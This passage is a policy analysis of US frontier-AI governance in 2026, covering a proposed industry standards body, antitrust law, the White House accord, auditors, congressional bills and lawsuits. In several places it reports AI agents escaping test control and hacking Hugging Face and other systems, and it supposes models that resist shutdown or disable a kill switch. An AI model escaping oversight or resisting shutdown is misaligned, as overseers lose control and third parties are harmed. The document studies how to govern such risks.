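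The White House did not publish the draft, so it is unclear whether the SEC would still have been the supervisor, or what would have happened to a company that refused to join. Without a statute, the president could not have forced a company to join.

Hassabis had lobbied officials for the idea, and many executives supported it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk did not, although in July Musk had called Hassabis's plan thoughtful. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, reports that the three spoke to Trump separately. They worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up, which frustrated some of his officials.

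The worry was reasonable, because the companies with the most experts could easily end up writing tests that suited their own models. But a supervising agency was the main protection against that, and blocking the order removed the agency from the plan without stopping the three companies. Blocking it also ensured that nobody could make Meta, Nvidia or Musk's xAI join, which may have mattered more to the objectors.

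Officials complained that they could not build a consensus when the industry was divided and chief executives kept contacting Trump directly. Vice President Vance was suspicious of companies that asked for regulation, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

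The authority would write rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and the qualifications of outside auditors, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would also turn the three companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers with their tests, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, to be chief executive, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden.

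By early December there was no public sign that the authority had opened, appointed a chief executive or published a standard.

The standards body's planned functions would be useful even without legal force. If one developer found that its supposedly isolated agents could reach a shared message board, a common reporting system would let the others check for the same fault within days. By certifying auditors, the body would also fill a gap in the White House accord, which requires companies to hire auditors but does not specify who qualifies. But the auditors would then depend on their clients' organisation for permission to work, which is a good reason to have someone else certify them.

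The authority would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. Membership would be voluntary, no government agency would approve its rules or hear appeals, and the companies have not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. If OpenAI disliked a test result, it could leave the authority and release the model anyway, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA to avoid a penalty can no longer trade securities for customers.

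Private bodies can impose some discipline by contract. Members could agree to pay penalties, and a bank might refuse to buy an uncertified model. INPO has no legal power over nuclear plants either, but it operates alongside a government agency that can close them. The authority would have no such agency to support it, only officials who might again use export controls unpredictably.

Smaller developers had a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for rules but objected to letting those companies write them. An independent board might address this complaint, but the companies have not described how they would choose one.

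### When competitors agree on safety rules

The word "cartel" also has a legal meaning. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide.

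The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object only to an agreement between rivals, not to a company slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

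The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds automatically, such as price-fixing between competitors. They judge most others, including most product standards, under the **rule of reason**, which has three steps:

- the plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market;
- the defendants show that it also helps competition, for instance by making products better or easier to compare;
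- the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release any model that failed a shared hacking test. Subscribers could say that the agreement kept better models from them. The companies could reply that customers want systems that behave safely, and that a common test helps them choose. The subscribers might then suggest publishing each model's score and letting customers decide. That would protect a customer who is worried about buying an unsafe product, but not a hospital that somebody else attacks with the model. Protecting the hospital is the best reason for the agreement, but it is hard to describe as a benefit to competition.

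The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that defendants cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, since Congress has already chosen competition. The AI plaintiffs take the same position. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

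An agreement to slow development is therefore much riskier than one on how to test a model, and a court might even rule it automatically illegal as a limit on output. Still, several executives publicly praising the same essay is weak evidence that they made an agreement, and the plaintiffs in the lawsuit would also have to show that the agreement harmed them.

A 2004 statute gives standards bodies limited antitrust protection by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to their standard-setting. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time also pays only actual damages if it loses, rather than triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. One run by three large developers might not meet those conditions. The statute also does not protect the companies that take part,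 which have far more money than the body.

Government supervision can provide stronger protection against antitrust suits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court let the broker sue under antitrust law, in large part because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. The Standards Authority's members would risk a similar suit if they all refused to deal with a company that the authority had not certified.

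### A lawful way for them to cooperate

In his essay, Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue them, but that would not stop their customers from suing.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones, for what they do under the agreement. The government used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Thomas had already suggested using section 708 to set up an early version of an AI regulator.

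The procedure has several safeguards. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, must first find that conditions may directly threaten the national defence or preparations for it. The sponsoring official must certify that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials attend the companies' meetings and keep records, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Companies lose the defence if they act outside the agreement or use it in order to break antitrust law.

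In 2018 Congress set most of the DPA, including the power Biden used to demand information, to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress extended it. Congress exempted section 708, so a lapse elsewhere in the act could prevent mandatory reporting without ending the authority for voluntary agreements.

An agreement to share incident reports and hacking tests would fit section 708 fairly well, because foreign attackers could exploit the same weaknesses. An agreement to slow development would be harder to justify to this administration. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". There is no public sign that officials have begun the section 708 procedure for frontier AI.

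### The accord of 29 September

Zuckerberg, who had helped stop the industry-funded regulator, was responsible for much of what replaced it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about an industry pledge at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that he proposed it there and later drafted it. The following week Trump and six executives signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

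The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Huang of Nvidia. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for instance for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and that keep models from breaking into computer systems;
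- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

The accord also states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to the position of Meta, which ETV Bharat describes as opposing any public or private body governing the whole industry. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but no company has to adopt what the others prefer.

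Some important companies did not join the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and Palantir's Alex Karp among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the first voluntary commitments in 2023. xAI, a major developer that had not joined those commitments, did sign the accord.

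Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". But a constitution binds people who never signed it, and courts can enforce it. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. The Federal Trade Commission might still act against a company that deceived customers about complying with it. Amodei said after signing that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

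The president's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had argued, in part, that federal officials knew of their scheme to support prices. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The companies should be fairly safe discussing how to test models, but not discussing when to release them.

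The four layers cover hacking by unreleased models better than a review before release would, because they apply during training and specifically mention models that hack into other systems. They should therefore have applied to OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face attack. The board committee could also help. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the attack. A safety team that can report directly to independent directors is harder to ignore, provided that the directors are willing to confront the chief executive. That may be difficult at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the board.

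### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

When he announced the accord, Trump spoke of appointing about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials from several agencies. It is separate from the Justice Department's similarly named task force.

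Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Crowell & Moring reports that the four have 120 days to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

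The Force mainly coordinates policy. A White House announcement cannot give it legal power over companies, though its members lead agencies that have some legal power of their own. Ferguson's role could be useful if the government sponsored an agreement under section 708, since the Attorney General would have to consult him.

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the Force met the six companies and agreed on one, which CNA (2026) quotes from the White House's statement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline.

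| Date | What each company promised | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a test or delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and what the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | When the controls must work |
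| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company has kept the accord | What happens if the committee finds a violation |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything, since a reporter can ask in January who its auditor is. The order of the dates is odd, though, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have any minimum standards to audit. The directors are also supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, so they may have little to examine in their first review.

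### What the auditors would audit

Under the accord, a company could keep its promise to hire an auditor without anyone learning much from the audit. For example, it could hire a consulting firm on 30 December, show it a set of written procedures and ask whether staff followed them. The firm might find that they did and report this to the board in a private letter.

**Independence.** The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the work. Accountants who audit listed companies have the same conflict of interest, but the law bars them from selling most kinds of consulting to those clients, and the accounting board inspects their work. The accord contains neither protection, so an AI auditor could advise a company on building the controls it then audits.

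The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company means to record only one in a thousand of its agents' actions, an auditor could correctly report that the system works as intended. It would be much better to assess whether the system would catch an agent that tried to escape. The safety frameworks that California requires have the same weakness.

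**Access.** The accord does not mention model weights, internal logs, unreleased models or interviews with staff. Anthropic had already gone further in September, when Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. An auditor with that access could look for problems that nobody at the company had mentioned, which would not be possible from written policies alone.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and no one has to publish anything. The 2023 commitments were hard for outsiders to check even though they included a promise to publish reports on new models. Publishing the full audit could reveal security weaknesses, but a short public statement of what the auditor examined and whether serious problems remained would reveal very little to an attacker.

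State law may settle some of this first. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois requires safety audits and that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. If the six companies hired auditors who met a state's requirements, the accord would become more demanding without any change to its text.

### Whether voluntary standards lead to law or delay it

The accord's supporters regard it as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not "the only thing we will ever do", and its text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

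Experience with voluntary audits could improve a later statute. Nobody yet knows how long a good audit of a frontier developer takes or what access auditors need. A law based on a wrong guess might be hard to correct, whereas companies can change a voluntary method within weeks. The electricity industry's history offers some support for starting with voluntary audits, because utilities wrote reliability standards for decades before Congress made such standards compulsory.

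The same history is a warning, since Congress acted only after a huge blackout. Voluntary standards gave Congress something to build on but also made it easier to wait. Reluctance to legislate was already strong in 2026. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress cannot agree on any. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

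Critics think the accord relies too much on the companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race could reduce the risks. This goes too far, because a competent internal team could prevent some accidents without any of these, but Pascal is right that the accord does little about competition. A company that spends six months fixing its controls can still lose customers to one that does not. AP also notes that the signatories were already taking some of the promised steps.

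The accord seems more likely to delay legislation than to prepare for it, mainly because so little of what the companies learn has to become public. Six candid audit reports could help legislators write a much better law, but under the present terms legislators may get none, and opponents of a law can point out that the companies have already hired auditors. The Standards Authority could be more useful to Congress if it published detailed tests and rules for auditors, which legislators could adopt or direct an agency to enforce.

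## Bills in Congress and enforcement of existing law, June to December 2026

Members of Congress began drafting binding rules for frontier AI months before the White House accord, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026. Meanwhile, federal and state officials investigated AI companies under much older laws against deceiving customers and endangering the public, and California sued one of the companies.

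### Four drafts of a federal law

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft would have required frontier developers to report on their models and hire outside auditors, with possible civil penalties for those that failed to. None of these duties would have required a developer to get permission to release a model. The draft also included a three-year restriction on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

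Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

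On 23 July Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a narrower bill written with Trahan that deals only with frontier models. The same day Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). Anthropic was privately offering legislators its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October.

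| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties for bigger companies | Those earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing to develop | Frontier developers |
| Enforcer | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce Department |
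| Permission to release | Not needed, but large developers must register | Not needed | Not needed |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Proof required | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A serious incident has already happened outside testing | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act |
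| Highest penalty | $10 million a day and ten years in prison | $20 million a day | Not reported |
| State AI laws | Overrides those on frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports | No effect | Overrides similar laws, and may limit state courts |
| Stage reached | In House committees | Introduced in the House | Not introduced |

### Assessors and the companies that hire them

The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's plan for competing private regulators, since developers would choose among licensed assessors. The assessor would report at least every six months and examine models that the developer used only internally.

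The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, so a sufficiently useful model could pass while being very dangerous. For example, a model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected loss would be only $20 billion.

If the assessor recommended changes, the developer would have to respond within 14 days, but the bill does not expressly require the developer to make the changes. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Assessors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so a careless assessor would mainly risk losing its licence.

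Anthropic's draft also includes evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collected reactions from people who had read the text. In it, Bullock warned that without licences, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits, but he preferred Anthropic's rules on how much auditors may see.

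### How officials could stop a model

Suppose the FRONTIER Act were law and the Commerce Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, suspending a model at once because the danger left no time for notice. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April, after showing that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

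Until the order became final, courts could review only constitutional claims against it. The nineteen-day Fable 5 episode could therefore have ended before a judge considered the evidence. But Anthropic would have received a statement of the danger and of the conditions for ending the suspension, which Lutnick's letter did not include.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage another shutdown through export controls, though it might not prevent one. Officials could say they were keeping technology from a foreign military, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their reason.

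Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that Anthropic's draft bill would not let officials block a model that might kill only a few people. The draft and the FRONTIER Act both use thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The larger difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the draft, said that officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer.

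Bullock considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but saw a case for limiting powers that a president could use against a disfavoured company. After June, Anthropic could realistically fear such treatment. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible safeguard, because judges can act within hours in an emergency. It is much harder to defend making officials rule out every alternative while a disaster is imminent.

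The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to cut off users' access to their AI systems and shut those systems down. Officials could order a shutdown if, for instance, a model had resisted being switched off or unintentionally killed ten people. The company could appeal but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* pointed out that a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch.

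The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the attack. Officials could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents got out. The text dates from 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and the bill's sponsors could easily correct the wording.

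The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were already below that threshold, dangerous models could fall outside the law, including its emergency powers, until Congress amended it. The AI Kill Switch Act handles this problem better by having officials revise its definitions every year.

### What the states would lose

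The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as the state laws that the FRONTIER Act targets. In return, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue over violations. States could also keep enforcing laws that do not single out AI developers, such as those against fraud.

Anthropic's draft bill would go further. Calvin read one provision as barring states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model, even to protect residents from an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic then called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

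### What aviation regulation would mean for AI

The regulator that Amodei wanted, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), would be much stricter than anything in the draft from his company, Anthropic. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe before an airline can use it, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that a model was dangerous.

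A new airliner needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will use analysis, laboratory tests and flights to prove that the design meets them. If the design has a feature that the rules did not anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions for it. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should normally have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. The factory then needs its own certificate, and so does each aircraft it builds. The FAA can ground the aircraft later.

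Nobody can calculate a failure probability like one in a billion for a frontier model, because nobody knows all the ways it might fail or what its users will ask it to do. Aviation certification is also slow. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017, and a frontier model would be obsolete years before a review that long ended. An AI agency could require developers to prove safety, as aviation regulators do, but it would need much quicker and less conclusive tests.

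Congress lets the FAA delegate much of its checking of aircraft because the agency has too few engineers to do it all. At Boeing, a unit of company employees approves many tests and designs on the FAA's behalf. These employees understand the aircraft better than most officials could, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers.

The 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and changed how it handled, so Boeing added software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. After faulty readings triggered it, two aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

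Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and the deception kept the software out of the pilots' manuals. In 2020 a House committee found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known about safety problems and had not told the agency. Congress kept delegation, but that year it required the FAA to approve each member of the units that act for it and restricted delegation on new safety-critical features.

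An AI agency would probably depend on developers' staff at least as heavily as the FAA depends on aircraft manufacturers' staff. Developers' staff could reasonably confirm that their company had run an agreed test. It would be riskier to let them decide whether a change was important enough to report, which is roughly where the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX went wrong. The FAA had treated the aircraft as a modification of a 1960s design. AI developers would want similar treatment for updated models, but a small update, such as access to a new tool, can make an old model much more dangerous.

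None of the four drafts would create such an agency. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer, because it would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### When a broken safety promise is deception

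The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

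A broken safety promise can be deceptive if it was specific enough. "We take safety seriously" is too vague, but a company that says it tests every model for hacking ability, and doesn't, has made a false statement of fact. If a company that signed the White House accord falsely announced that it had hired its external auditor, the FTC would have a plausible case. It would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. It probably would matter to a bank choosing an AI supplier, but it might not to someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

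The FTC has punished broken promises before. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company accepted an order to change its practices. Facebook then violated the order and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. The eight-year gap illustrates a weakness of the statute. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it has to obtain an order and wait for the company to break it. The law also gives developers a reason not to make promises about their tests, since the FTC could later accuse them of breaking those promises.

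In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models. There was no public sign of charges by early December.

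These demands may be more useful than any eventual fine, because the FTC can ask a court to enforce them and so obtain records that a company would never give a voluntary auditor. But the FTC investigates possible violations of consumer law, so it may have no reason to ask about a dangerous model that a company has never sold or described to anyone.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

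International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court would weigh that harm against the testing's social value.

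The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The nuisance claim is more ambitious, because much of the harm it describes, such as attacks on hospitals and power grids, has not happened. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean that the agents attacked other companies 80 times.

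OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their own systems also broke into places they should not have. Those reports help OpenAI argue that it was not unusually careless, but they do not excuse a false statement about its testing.

California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI's foundation and its operating company are both defendants, so 80 violations would cost them a trivial $400,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

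The most useful remedy would be a court order governing OpenAI's future conduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. A court could impose, on OpenAI alone, a safety standard that Congress has not enacted. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

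In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the same attack, according to the office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states had already sued the company over harm from its chatbots.

### Punishment afterwards or permission beforehand

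Suing after a model causes harm has advantages over testing models before release. Officials do not have to predict which models will cause harm, and companies with safe products do not have to wait to release them. A court can also examine evidence of what happened, which is not available to a tester who has a few weeks to guess what harm a model might cause.

But a penalty deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $300 million by releasing a model a month early, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the early release would be harmful on balance. But if the company has only $20 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $200 million, which is less than the extra $300 million it would earn.

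Lawsuits and fines should usually be enough for fraud, ordinary break-ins and false advertising. Requiring permission before release suits catastrophic risks better, but it also delays safe models, and how well it works depends on how good the tests are.

The FRONTIER Act is a compromise that would let developers release models without permission but let officials step in when they saw a disaster coming. Somebody would have to notice the danger in time, so the assessors' access to the companies' internal work may matter more than the size of the fines. The Act would also leave the government with the burden of proof when the evidence is still uncertain, whereas Amodei's aviation-style approach would hold a model back in that situation.

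### Prospects in the new Congress

Trump is the biggest obstacle to all of these bills. In September he said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

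Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes there. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

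In September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, another Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would require AI developers to show that they were taking reasonable precautions and let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test their products. Thune argued that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without losing the AI race. House Speaker Mike Johnson, also a Republican, said that Congress should not rush, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

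Supporters of regulation answer that waiting has become politically risky. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" because the public is paying attention and states keep passing laws. That pressure could lead the parties to negotiate, but they would still have to agree on what to pass. Some legislators want an emergency shutdown power, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

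The hardest issue is how far the bill should override state law. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it will expire with the old Congress in January 2027 unless it passes first. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than it is, and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. They would make the bill easier for Democrats to support, but companies that want one national rule and the Republicans whose votes could override a veto would gain much less from it.
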